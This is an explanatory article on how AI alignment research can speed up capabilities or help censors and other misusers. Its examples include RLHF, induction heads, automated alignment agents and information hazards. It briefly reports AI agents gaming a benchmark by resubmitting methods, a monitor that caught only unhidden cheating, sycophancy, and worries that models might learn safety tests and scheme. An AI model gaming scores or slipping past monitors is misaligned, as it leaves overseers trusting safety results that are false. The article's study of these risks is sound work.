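# Dual-Use Risks of AI Alignment Research and How to Handle Them

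## What makes alignment research dual-use

AI alignment research is technical work meant to make AI systems act as people intend, or to detect when they do not. It includes training methods that shape a system's behaviour, tests for dangerous tendencies, and studies of what happens inside a trained network. It usually aims to reduce the risk of serious accidents and misuse. But the results can also help developers build more powerful systems, or help governments, companies or individuals do harm with existing ones. Research that can be used in both ways is called "dual-use", an older term from nuclear technology and the life sciences.

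### Alignment, capabilities and usefulness

Researchers disagree about what alignment is. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) defines it as the extent to which a system acts as its developer intended. Others require only that the system try to do what its operator wants, so an honest mistake does not make it misaligned. Still others reserve the word for systems that do what is morally right. A system aligned in this moral sense would refuse to work for a tyrant, so this definition excludes much of the worry about misuse. Guest and colleagues chose their definition because the most advanced systems seem in practice to be aligned with their developers, and such alignment does not guarantee that the developer is moral.

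Capabilities are what a system can do. Guest and colleagues consider a system more capable if it performs better at some set of tasks, or equally well on average over a wider set. Capabilities overlap with alignment. For example, a translation program full of errors is weak and also fails to act as its developer intended.

Much of the debate concerns two lines of work. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers collect these judgements, for instance by asking people which of two answers they prefer, and train a second model to predict the preferences. They then adjust the original model until its answers earn high predicted scores. Because developers do not have to write a formula for a good answer, the method is valuable for tasks that are easy to judge but hard to specify.

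Interpretability researchers try to reconstruct the procedure that a trained neural network carries out. The network consists of a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted automatically, and a person cannot identify the procedure by looking at the numbers. The researchers hope to catch systems that deceive their users, but they may also learn how to design better networks.

Making a system better aligned can also make it more useful. Guest and colleagues give the example of a company that builds a chatbot for its own staff. If alignment work makes the answers more helpful to the company, the chatbot is more useful because it is more aligned. The same goes for chatbots that companies sell to the public, since customers will pay more for a system that does what they ask. Often the same technique can make models both more useful and safer. Developers have used RLHF to improve a model's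 summaries of text and to make models decline harmful requests.

Alignment methods benefit whoever directs the system. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) describes them as tools with no purpose of their own. The training that stops a chatbot from giving out bomb-making instructions can also stop it from discussing a historical event. The paper cites the Chinese chatbots DeepSeek and Ernie Bot, which refuse to talk about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) makes a similar point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical future system that matches or exceeds people at all or nearly all intellectual work. Deliberately using AGI to set up a dictatorship would require a fair degree of alignment, because the operator would need the system to follow instructions.

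Alignment need not make misuse easier. A system that follows a well-meaning developer's intentions will refuse to help a malicious user. Guest and colleagues mention an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that had been trained for helpfulness but not yet for harmlessness. When an outside tester role-played a radical who wanted to slow AI down, the model suggested assassinating specific leaders in the field and named them. That version was in one sense well aligned with its user. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that preventing misalignment and preventing misuse conflict to varying degrees, depending on the circumstances. They think some alignment methods could in principle avoid adding to misuse risk, but many current ones plausibly add to it.

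### Three senses of "dual-use"

Charlie Steiner (2023), in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, points out that people run together several meanings of the word.

In the nuclear sense of the term, a technology is dual-use if it can by itself serve a good or a bad purpose, as nuclear technology can produce electricity or bombs. An AI example is software that searches for new medicines but could search for poisons instead. The label depends only on the technology, not on what other researchers will do next. The life sciences have a stricter category, dual-use research of concern. It covers work whose products someone could directly misapply, with broad consequences for public health and safety, according to a definition quoted in a literature digest by Nonlinear, an incubator for new projects.

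Alignment researchers often use "dual-use" to describe work that advances both alignment and capabilities, even when nobody involved has a bad purpose. For example, "AI safety via debate" (2018) proposes a safety technique in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, and it also describes how the technique could improve accuracy at classifying images.

Steiner's own definition of dual-use depends on what the research leads to. He pictures research as a tech tree, the chart in a strategy game that shows which inventions unlock others. Several versions of superintelligent AI lie far along the tree, some safe and some disastrous, and the hastiest researchers start building any version as soon as it becomes available. Humanity's aim is to unlock a safe version before a disastrous one. Some players want knowledge, some want profit, some want the nearest superintelligence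 whether or not it is safe, and some share the aim but are hard to coordinate with. A technology is "good" if getting it without effort would improve the chances of a safe outcome, given the state of the game and how everyone else plays, and "bad" if it would worsen them. Research is dual-use in the tech-tree sense when it is an important prerequisite of both good and bad later technologies.

Robustness, a system's ability to cope with unusual inputs, is one example. A researcher may need it as one part of a larger alignment plan, but someone else can take the published result, use it to make systems work in new domains, and ignore the rest of the plan.

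Steiner's tech-tree sense of "dual-use" does not always agree with the usual test of whether work advances both alignment and capabilities. A method that makes existing products five per cent better advances capabilities, but Steiner worries about it less than about work that unlocks a new ability. His sense stays closest to the outcome that people care about. It is also the hardest to apply, because it requires forecasting what other people will invent, and he admits that nobody knows the shape of the tree. To help imagine the possibilities, he suggests asking whether other people would like to use the work too, and how someone could use it for something unrelated to alignment.

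Steiner considers all alignment research with direct applications dual-use, because alignment is itself a type of capability. However capable a system is, it is useless to its owner if it does not do what the owner wants. He finds this partly reassuring, because a method that makes a bad system feasible could presumably also help make a good one. But better-behaved systems also raise the economic value of building larger ones, and developers may build those before anyone understands how to make them safe. He urges particular care with research on components such as robustness, since their appeal is that many people can use them.

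Steiner argues that even a few alignment researchers can affect capabilities, because the number of people working on any given topic is small. He put the overall ratio at roughly 300,000 AI workers to 300 alignment researchers, but counted only about 50 papers on robustness at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning, so one good paper amounted to a fiftieth of the subfield. Few of those papers dealt with the kind of robustness that matters for very advanced AI, so he lowered the relevant number to about ten. These figures are loose, because one conference is not a whole subfield and the step from fifty to ten is, by his own account, a guess. Guest and colleagues, by contrast, would find it surprising if incidental insights from alignment work had a major effect when so many actors are deliberately trying to build more capable systems.

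### Faster progress and direct misuse

A broad definition works best for practical decisions. A dual-use finding helps reduce risk but also helps someone build more capable systems or misuse existing ones. A sensible decision about a finding has to consider these two harms separately.

Alignment research can speed up progress towards dangerous systems even if nobody intends harm. An unintended advance in capabilities from this research is called a capabilities externality, after the economist's term for a side effect that falls on outsiders. Guest and colleagues call it a "relative progress problem" when alignment work does more for capabilities than for safeguards. Alignment research can also help a misuser directly, which they call the "bad principal problem". The principal is the person or organisation whose intentions the system follows, and the problem arises when the principal wants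 to do harm, as a totalitarian government might with mass surveillance.

A finding can pose a serious risk of one kind and little risk of the other. A cheaper way to make a chatbot avoid a list of topics would interest a censor but do little to advance the next generation of models. An insight into network design could speed up work at every laboratory but give a criminal nothing usable this year. Guest and colleagues also propose different remedies for the two risks. They suggest that researchers consider sharing some findings only with people who work on safeguards, to address the relative progress problem. Their main proposals against bad principals are to keep malicious actors from getting large computing clusters and the weights of powerful models (the numbers that make up the trained network).

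Some people do not consider faster AI progress harmful at all, since more capable AI brings benefits, a point Guest and colleagues grant. Others accept that the externality exists but think it is too small to matter. A third argument is that alignment research may become easier once researchers can study the risky systems themselves with help from advanced AI, which would make the present balance between safety and capabilities matter less. Guest and colleagues answer that even if this is right, the balance will still matter at some point.

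Their own standard is the ratio of progress on safeguards to progress on capabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of an international meeting in May 2026, similarly aims for safety research to keep pace with capabilities. On this view, some acceleration of capabilities is acceptable if safeguards advance more. Readers who find none of this persuasive may still care about misuse. Ball and Hackemann base their argument on censorship and manipulation, and they do not call for a halt to alignment research.

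### Information hazards

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) is the standard philosophical treatment of how true knowledge can do damage. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it.

Bostrom sorted these hazards in two ways. One list goes by the form in which information travels:

- A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
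- An idea hazard lies in a general thought. The idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction may be all the guidance that a well-prepared developer needs.
- An attention hazard arises when someone draws notice to facts that are already public. An adversary has countless possible ways to do harm, and a hint about which of them are promising shortens the search.

The remaining items on that list are templates, signals and vivid presentation. These distinctions matter to anyone withholding part of a result, because a team that publishes a paper without its code withholds the data but still reveals the idea. A conspicuous refusal to publish can also backfire, because an adversary may infer that the secret is worth having.

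Bostrom's other list sorts hazards by their effects, from military danger to film spoilers. Two of its entries come close to the two harms of alignment research. An enemy hazard arises when an adversary grows stronger by obtaining information, and a development hazard when progress in a field creates dangerous abilities, regardless of who is competing. His main example of a development hazard is early research in quantum and particle physics, which laid the groundwork for nuclear weapons. The match is imperfect, since his development hazards include technologies that many kinds of people could easily abuse.

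None of this is a case for secrecy. Bostrom set out to catalogue harms, not to estimate how common they are, and he thought the best response in many cases was to carry on as if the hazard did not exist. He described two general attitudes and found it hard to say which was better. The first is that society should choose more carefully which knowledge to promote, and that outsiders should take part because scholars are biased towards their own fields. The second is that society should stay committed to free inquiry, given its historical benefits and the dangers of trying to curtail it. He also warned that policies to restrict information have often served special interests.

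The meaning of "infohazard" is disputed. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*, wanted to keep the word for information that a person would rather not hear, such as the ending of a novel. He settled on "exfohazard" for information that society would prefer nobody knew, even if it might benefit the person who learns it, such as a cheap recipe for nuclear weapons. One reader replied that people in biodefence already used Bostrom's broader meaning of "infohazard" and should keep it. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* likewise treats harm to the knower as only one part of Bostrom's concept.

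The broader meaning suits alignment research because the people at risk are third parties, not the researcher who reads about a new training method. In *"Infohazard" is a predominantly conflict-theoretic concept*, jessicata (2021) observes that harmful truths are easy to construct when people's interests conflict, but are odd exceptions when their interests agree. Calling a finding hazardous is therefore usually a claim about somebody else's aims, and that claim can be wrong.

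### Red-teaming, public debate and preregistered policies

External red-teaming means paying or inviting outsiders to find out how an organisation's model, project or policy can fail. Guest and colleagues recommend it for research plans as well as finished systems. A team seeking funding for alignment work would have to explain in detail why the work reduces risk, and critics would then look for flaws in the explanation.

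Public debate lets people criticize the rules themselves. Guest and colleagues suggest that funders publish their approach to supporting alignment work so that a wide range of people can criticize it. Researchers have also argued about secrecy on the web forum LessWrong, whose index of posts on *Information hazards* includes Vanessa Kosoy's *Needed: AI infohazard policy* (September 2020).

A handling policy is a set of written rules on who may learn a finding, who decides, and on what grounds. The AI company Conjecture posted one for its own staff on the same forum. Preregistering such a policy means fixing and dating it before anyone knows the results, so that outsiders can see any later change. If a team writes its rules after getting an exciting result, it already knows which rules would let it publish.

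## How alignment findings end up advancing capabilities or misuse

Alignment work can advance capabilities in six ways. Researchers may discover something that improves a model directly, or something that gives capabilities researchers an idea. Alignment researchers may also build tools that speed up development, or make products more useful, which brings in money for the next generation of models. Some people may spend safety funding on capabilities, and warnings about powerful AI may persuade others to build it. Guest and colleagues cover most of these routes and suspect that some matter little.

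### Diverted funding and talk of danger

Funding meant for alignment could end up supporting capabilities research, though this is hard to prove. A researcher who wants to build stronger systems can describe the project as alignment when applying for a grant. Reviewers may struggle to object, because reasonable people disagree about whether a given piece of work mostly helps alignment or capabilities. Both kinds of work also need computing power and machine-learning expertise, so a grant for one can easily pay for the other. Guest and colleagues think the danger is greatest when a funder gives large sums for a broadly defined purpose. They worry most about vague proposals for a "Manhattan Project" or a "CERN" for AI safety, though they think a well-run version could do a great deal of good. They do not cite an actual case of a grant being diverted.

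There is better evidence that warnings about AI's dangers can backfire. Arguments that AI could be catastrophic often include the claim that it could be extremely powerful, and some listeners act on that claim alone, or fear that others will. Guest and colleagues note that concern about large-scale risks helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, which are all leading developers of AI capabilities. Guest and colleagues do not estimate how much each organisation has also done for safety, and they think one more warning may make little difference because AI's power already gets so much public attention. That seems right for new warnings, but the earlier ones had a substantial effect. Restricting access to technical results would probably not have prevented it, since the founders were reacting to a general argument.

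### RLHF and the market for useful models

The best-documented way alignment findings advance capabilities is by making models more useful, and RLHF is the main example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to make GPT-3, a model trained to predict the next word of internet text, follow instructions. The resulting models, called InstructGPT, had 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). People then compared how the models answered the kinds of requests that customers sent to OpenAI's service.

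The raters preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to the full GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT's answer 85% of the time (±3 points). Some of that advantage was available without RLHF, since adding a few examples to GPT-3's prompt reduced InstructGPT's share to 71% (±4 points).

These ratings measure which answer people liked, and a model can give answers people like more without being able to solve harder problems. The distinction hardly matters for investment, because customers pay for answers they like. In January 2022 OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for developers using its service. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) credits "techniques developed through our alignment research" for the models' improvement.

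Guest and colleagues write that a developer that earns more can spend more on its next training run, that better models help engineers build the next ones, and that rivals respond. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly declared a "code red" after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Greater safety can also encourage harmful deployment, a problem Guest and colleagues call the "dangerous valley". A company will not release a system so erratic that a disaster would probably ruin the company. Moderate alignment may lower the risk enough to make a release profitable, even though society would still be better off without it because society bears much of the damage from any accident. More alignment would make the release good for society too, but a project that stops halfway can leave people worse off than before.

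Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, wrote the best-known defence of RLHF research in a 2023 post. He argued mainly that developers could have captured nearly the same commercial value without RLHF, by training models to imitate good answers, and that somebody would have built RLHF anyway as the need for it grew. He expected accidental gains from safety research to account for little of the field's overall advance, because safety researchers are few and are not trying to speed it up. He also argued that holding RLHF back would have created an overhang, a stock of easy improvements that developers could later pick up all at once. He did not claim that every improvement to RLHF counts as progress on alignment.

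One commenter on the post found the defence hard to reconcile with the recent success of ChatGPT, which the commenter thought differed substantially from GPT-3 only in its use of RLHF. ChatGPT had set Google and Microsoft racing and raised OpenAI's valuation, and the commenter guessed that this was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. The commenter also did not think RLHF was inevitable, because no other laboratory focused on capabilities, except possibly Anthropic, had set up its own version.

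Christiano thought someone else would probably have developed RLHF. The team he believed had built ChatGPT specialised in reinforcement learning, and he thought it would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. He also pointed to two earlier OpenAI models, one trained on answers that reviewers rated highly and a later one trained with full RLHF. The comparisons he had seen showed only a modest difference between them.

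Other commenters credited the chat window, which was free and easy to use. One disagreed, having tried to hold conversations with the older model and found it much worse.

The critic soon drew another argument from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which behaved so badly that the critic called it "economically unviable". Another forum user guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, the next best method had failed to produce a saleable product. But the argument depends on that guess, and the chatbot could have failed for other reasons.

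The two sides disagreed less once they put numbers on the effect. The critic guessed that the world was investing $200–500 billion in AI in 2023, which would make an extra $10 billion 2–5% of the total. Christiano could accept that. He estimated that an increase of this size would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. The critic thought this money would go towards AGI more directly than most AI investment and might count for three to five times as much, which would turn Christiano's one or two weeks into three to ten. The critic also saw a smaller chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies far worse.

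All these figures are guesses about the effect of ChatGPT as a whole. RLHF's share of that effect depends on whether imitation would have worked nearly as well, which the two never settled.

Another commenter replied that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, as Christiano argued, then his work had achieved nothing for safety either. He answered that most scientific contributions make something happen sooner. Earlier development has both harms and benefits, and the only way to judge it is to compare their sizes. Guest and colleagues cite his view that RLHF may help alignment most as a building block for more sophisticated methods, but nobody in the exchange estimated the size of that benefit.

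### Induction heads, H3 and Hyena

The clearest case of capabilities researchers borrowing an idea comes from interpretability research. An induction head is a small component of a transformer, the network design behind most language models. It finds an earlier appearance of the current word in the text and makes the model more likely to repeat whatever came next. If "Marta Kowalska" has appeared once in a story, an induction head makes the model more likely to write "Kowalska" after the next "Marta". Researchers at Anthropic described these heads in 2022 and linked them to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without further training.

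*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post, traces how that finding influenced two new network designs. Transformers use a mechanism called attention, which compares each word with the others, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. The designers of H3 (short for "Hungry Hungry Hippos", December 2022) proposed using state space models instead, which keep a running summary of the text. With their design, doubling the length little more than doubles the computation, so a model can handle longer documents.

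The H3 paper sketches how a small attention model could perform associative recall, a task in which the model sees pairs of items and later has to supply the missing partner of one. It credits the induction-heads paper with inspiring the sketch. The paper on Hyena, a model that builds on H3, states that the work "would not have been possible" without inspiration from research on the inner workings of transformers.

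Capabilities researchers evidently read interpretability papers and use them. It is less clear whether this has changed the pace of AI. Even according to the forum post, H3 and Hyena would probably not bring advanced AI much closer. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, replied that he knew of other papers that credited interpretability for an advance, but of none that had contributed to state-of-the-art models. He attributed this to the "Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat designs that rely on human insight. Clever additions to a network usually stop helping as developers scale it up.

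Chan did not conclude that researchers should publish everything. Few of these advances last, so researchers learn very little from each harmless case, and a single lasting advance could have a very large effect.

The best evidence against him comes from a defender of the field, Potts (2025), whose *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that interpretability has improved AI many times. In 2013, two researchers developed a way to see which parts of an image a network was responding to, and the insight this gave them led directly to an image classifier that beat all others at the time. Potts also says that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, including H3. His most important example for today's chatbots is positional encoding, the way a transformer keeps track of word order. Researchers studied where the existing method fell short and found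 better ones, which helped make very long prompts possible.

Potts refutes the broad claim that understanding networks never produces lasting improvements. Chan himself had listed better positional encodings among the few additions that survived scaling. They disagree about what counts as interpretability. Potts includes any careful analysis of how networks learn and behave, much of it by people who were trying to improve the networks. His list gives much weaker support to the narrower worry that research done for safety has sped up progress on the leading models. Improving state space models doesn't necessarily improve the leading models, and nobody has shown that H3, which interpretability research inspired, is commercially important.

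Weak tools may also explain why interpretability has done little so far for either capabilities or safety. Potts admits that it has not come close to making AI safe. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour and fixed it by adjusting the training and the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to find the responsible part of the network. With better tools, developers could quickly see whether a network had learned a particular concept, which would help them both correct its training sooner and catch deception.

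Commenters on the forum post disagreed about whether capabilities or alignment would then gain more. One argued that capabilities would, because more people work on them and the problems are easier. Another replied that this does not follow, because one more way to make a model more capable may add little if many already exist, while a single workable alignment method could help a great deal if such methods are rare.

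The first commenter wanted researchers to study models' values directly, so that any use of the results would probably serve alignment. This would limit what people could do with a paper, but the other commenter pointed out that broad research is more likely to find problems nobody had thought to look for.

### AI systems that do alignment research

Alignment researchers are building AI agents that do parts of their job, and such agents could also speed up capabilities work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that leading models already help develop their successors, and asks whether they can also help alignment researchers. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) introduced an agent that further trains a model to reduce safety failures such as sycophancy, with little human involvement. They have released its code.

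Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, ran a much broader test covering ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the existing research, proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper. Once an AI monitor had approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about half an hour on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result. The agents shared their scores and code, so each could build on the others' attempts.

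The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together before taking a root, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. They also excluded any method that clearly lowered the model's performance in college-level knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

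The agents improved all ten scores. For every failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also mostly held up in Petri, a test in which an AI auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety proposed 30 methods covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

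The comparison favored the agents, because only they could revise their methods after seeing the scores. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it. Even so, an agent cost only about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour. Starting an agent from a human idea did not improve its results.

In an early trial on a much stronger system, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, it raised the alignment score to 65%. The version Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%. The score covers just the ten chosen failures, but a developer who could get this close with so little time and data would save a lot of work in preparing a product for sale.

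Chen and colleagues did not test whether a developer could keep such a system from doing capabilities research, but their design suggests that this would be difficult. The rule about general abilities excludes methods that make a model worse at mathematics but allows those that make it better. The rest of the procedure (reading papers, proposing a method, training a model, checking the score) does not depend on the score measuring safety. Chen and colleagues have published their code, so someone could replace the safety benchmarks with coding tests and leave most of the system unchanged. It might not work as well for coding, but Chen and colleagues expect capabilities to be the easier target because feedback on them is easier to obtain.

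A developer who wants to keep the agents on safety work is more likely to succeed. The monitor already rejected methods that broke the rules, such as copying a stronger model, and it could presumably reject off-topic work too. A later check of all 1,601 attempts found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, and none of the cheats became a reported result. But these are only the cases the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues say the agents were not trying hard to hide. Whoever runs the system also controls the monitor, so it cannot restrain an owner who wants capabilities research.

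Automation could also make safety look more advanced than it is. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Even agents that are not trying to sabotage the work can make systematic errors that neither they nor the people checking them notice, and a developer may then be confident in a system that is not aligned. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing failures that existing benchmarks can measure. Where no such benchmark exists, a laboratory that automates everything may advance capabilities while only appearing to advance safety.

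### Alignment for bad principals

The bad principal problem can arise without any advance in capabilities. Alignment makes a system more useful to a dangerous principal and, as Guest and colleagues point out, less risky to use. A government that wants to use AI for mass surveillance has less reason to hesitate if alignment makes the system less prone to catastrophic accidents. In 2023, training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars, so few people could become bad principals by building one. Guest and colleagues worried more about people who obtain an existing model's weights, because making a copy obey someone new costs far less.

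Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, consider governments and the companies that build large models as possible bad principals. They presented the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026. Every form of alignment suppresses or changes some output, and societies disagree about which speech is acceptable, so Ball and Hackemann limit their claim to clear cases. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves the private interests of a few powerful people at the expense of users who can neither see the decision nor challenge it.

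They sort the methods by the stage at which a developer applies them:

| Stage | Access needed | Computing power | Ease of change | Depth of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training text | The training process | Very high | Moderate to difficult | Fundamental |
| Alignment after the main training | The model's weights | Moderate to high | Moderate | Persistent |
| Control while people use the model | The running system | Negligible to moderate | Easy | Superficial |

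China provides examples of all three. Ball and Hackemann cite press reports that Chinese companies filter training text with lists of forbidden keywords on topics such as "inciting the subversion of state power". The internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions for testing whether a model gives "safe" answers. They also need 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse, about half of them about political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. *Financial Times* journalists saw control during use when the Chinese model Yi-large wrote an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replaced it with a refusal.

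A company's owner can do something similar. Elon Musk announced that he would "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, his company's chatbot, and Grok's tone soon changed. It promoted claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. The changes apparently came from edits to the system prompt, which take moments and cost almost nothing. Some of the edits had effects that probably nobody planned, including antisemitic answers and praise of Hitler.

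Ball and Hackemann consider the objection that they exaggerate the risk. A government that wants to censor can do so by other means, and China already keeps Western models out altogether. In liberal democracies, constitutions and courts limit what governments can impose, and the EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act restrict manipulation by companies. Ball and Hackemann reply that such laws work only where a state is willing and able to enforce them. In the United States, the Constitution would probably stop the government from ordering a company to make its model censor, but it might protect a company that chose to do so.

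Their cases show that censors control models at every stage where alignment researchers work, but not that alignment *research* made much difference. Keyword lists are an old censorship tool, and anyone who can write an instruction can edit a system prompt. The refusal prompts are better evidence, because a model has to be trained to decline thousands of political questions while staying helpful on everything else, and alignment researchers have made that kind of training easier. But nobody has measured how much worse Chinese chatbots would be at censorship if researchers elsewhere had published less. The argument is more convincing about future work, since a more precise filter for dangerous requests would also help censors filter dissent more precisely.

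Some people would go further and stop alignment research altogether, on the grounds that adults should decide for themselves what to read. They see tricks that get around a model's restrictions as a way to protect freedom, like the VPNs people use to evade internet censorship. Ball and Hackemann disagree, citing reported suicides linked to poorly aligned chatbots and the help that unrestricted models could give criminals and terrorists. They call instead for outside audits, public tests for political suppression, and competition between models so that people have alternatives.

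### Safety research as training data

Published safety research might also affect future models directly. Developers train language models on text from the internet, including papers and forum posts about how AI systems could deceive people and what tests researchers would use to catch them. Some alignment researchers worry that later models will learn the details of these tests. Others worry that a model trained on many accounts of treacherous AI will behave like the AI in them. Developers can filter out such material, but some will probably get through.

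Developers can train against any public test, so its results can mislead even when the model isn't scheming. When Chen and colleagues' agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests of the same failure. A developer who did the same could report an excellent safety score for a model that was hardly safer. Chen and colleagues addressed this by using several benchmarks and keeping another hidden from the agents. The same problem gives researchers a reason to leave some tests unpublished.

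The evidence that models pick up bad behaviour from descriptions of it is less direct. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models censored themselves when people wrote to them in Simplified Chinese. The models had learned this from public text that the Chinese government had filtered for years, so published text can change how a model behaves without its developers intending it. But government censorship affects a large share of what people publish in Simplified Chinese, while safety research makes up a tiny part of a model's training text.

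The 2,400 examples that improved the unfinished Claude model suggest that a small amount of text can sometimes have a large effect. However, those examples came late in training, and Claude Sonnet 5 had tried more than 50 solutions to find ones that worked. A few thousand papers scattered through an enormous collection of web pages may have much less effect. To find out, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models from scratch, with and without text about misaligned AI, and check whether any difference in behaviour remains after alignment training.

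## Assessing a project before it starts

Researchers can limit these harms most easily before a project begins, when they can still change the question. Once they have a result, they usually want to publish it, and they cannot reliably withdraw it after it is online. Some alignment researchers think it is often better not to look for a result that would be too risky to publish.

### Five steps

Suppose a team wants to train AI assistants to ask a question when an instruction is ambiguous, instead of guessing. The team should start by writing down how the work would reduce risk. "Making AI more trustworthy" would be too vague for anyone to dispute, so the team should name the failure it hopes to prevent, such as an agent deleting the wrong files because it misread a request. It should also say which systems fail this way and describe a result that would count against the idea.

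Next, the team lists the routes to capabilities or misuse that apply. For this project the main one is usefulness, since customers will pay for an agent that wastes less of their time. Guest and colleagues describe another danger that is easy to overlook, a "false sense of security". If alignment work makes a system look safer than it is, developers and governments may skip precautions they would otherwise take. That danger applies here because an agent that asks sensible questions could easily win more trust than it deserves.

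The third step is to estimate what would happen without the project. Companies already have strong reasons to make their systems useful, so Guest and colleagues warn that public money spent on usefulness may only replace private money. If a company would have trained its assistants to ask questions six months later anyway, the project only brings the harm and the benefit forward by six months.

For misuse, the comparison is with what people can already do. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring a model's "harmful capability uplift" as a ratio:

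U = performance of people with the AI ÷ performance of people without it

The people without the AI still have search engines and other ordinary tools, since the comparison would otherwise exaggerate the model's danger. A ratio of 1 means people do no better with the model than without it. If they fail completely without it and succeed with it, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues think such a case deserves the closest scrutiny. They designed the measure for models, but a team can apply the same idea to a finding by asking how much more a censor could do with the new method than with those already published.

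Fourth, the team works out who could act on the result and how soon, which depends on what they would need. Any company that trains its own models could copy the question-asking method within weeks, but a criminal with an ordinary chatbot account would gain nothing from it. Ideas can also spread quickly, as when the designers of H3 drew on the induction-heads paper in the year it came out.

Finally, the team records how confident it is, preferably as probabilities with dates. It might estimate a 90% chance that the method will change coding scores by less than two points, and a 3% chance that another laboratory will use it within two years to build agents that work unsupervised for much longer. These estimates will be rough, but somebody can check them later. A small pilot study that finds no effect shouldn't raise the team's confidence much. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that missing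 a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, so they want uplift studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold increase.

### The x-risk sheet

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) turned much of this into a questionnaire that researchers can fill in for a paper. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, one that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. The questionnaire has 15 questions, some with written answers and some with boxes to tick.

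The first eight questions concern the long-term effect on advanced AI. Researchers explain how the work reduces risk, directly or indirectly, and describe a future in which it would prevent a disaster. They then tick a box if the work has certain weaknesses. One is a large loss of performance, because developers under competitive pressure will not accept it unless regulators make them. Another is that the work depends on people being reliable.

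The next six questions cover the balance between safety and capabilities. Researchers explain why the work improves safety more than capabilities, then name a way it could hasten capabilities or existential risks. They tick boxes if the work advances ordinary capabilities research, if it helps with general goals such as reasoning, planning or efficiency, or if it improves safety by improving capabilities. They tick another box if people's skill at the task correlates with their general cognitive ability or education, because a model that improves at such a task may simply be getting smarter. They can record any doubts under the last question.

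The questionnaire has no pass mark, and Hendrycks and Mazeika say that no single answer is decisive. It lacks questions about who could use the result or how soon, and none of its questions requires a probability.

A risk sheet's value depends on the answers. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sample sheets for five papers, two of them their own. One of their own papers had introduced Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. When answering the sheet's question about hastening capabilities, they admitted that they had modified a widely used software library to produce text from GPT-2 more efficiently, and that this "contributes to general capabilities research". The answer is good because it names a specific thing that someone else could use.

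*The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on learning from specialists' feedback, has a similarly frank sheet. The sheet says that better reward models (the part of RLHF that predicts people's preferences) may make leading systems more capable and so hasten existential risk. It adds that the paper mainly demonstrates a problem and does not offer a general technique for solving it. Readers who think this underrates the danger can see where they disagree.

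A short answer can also be enough. *Representation Engineering* (2023) argues in its sheet that the method adjusts the behaviour of a fixed model and so does not broadly improve general capabilities. Anyone can test this by scoring the model with and without the adjustment.

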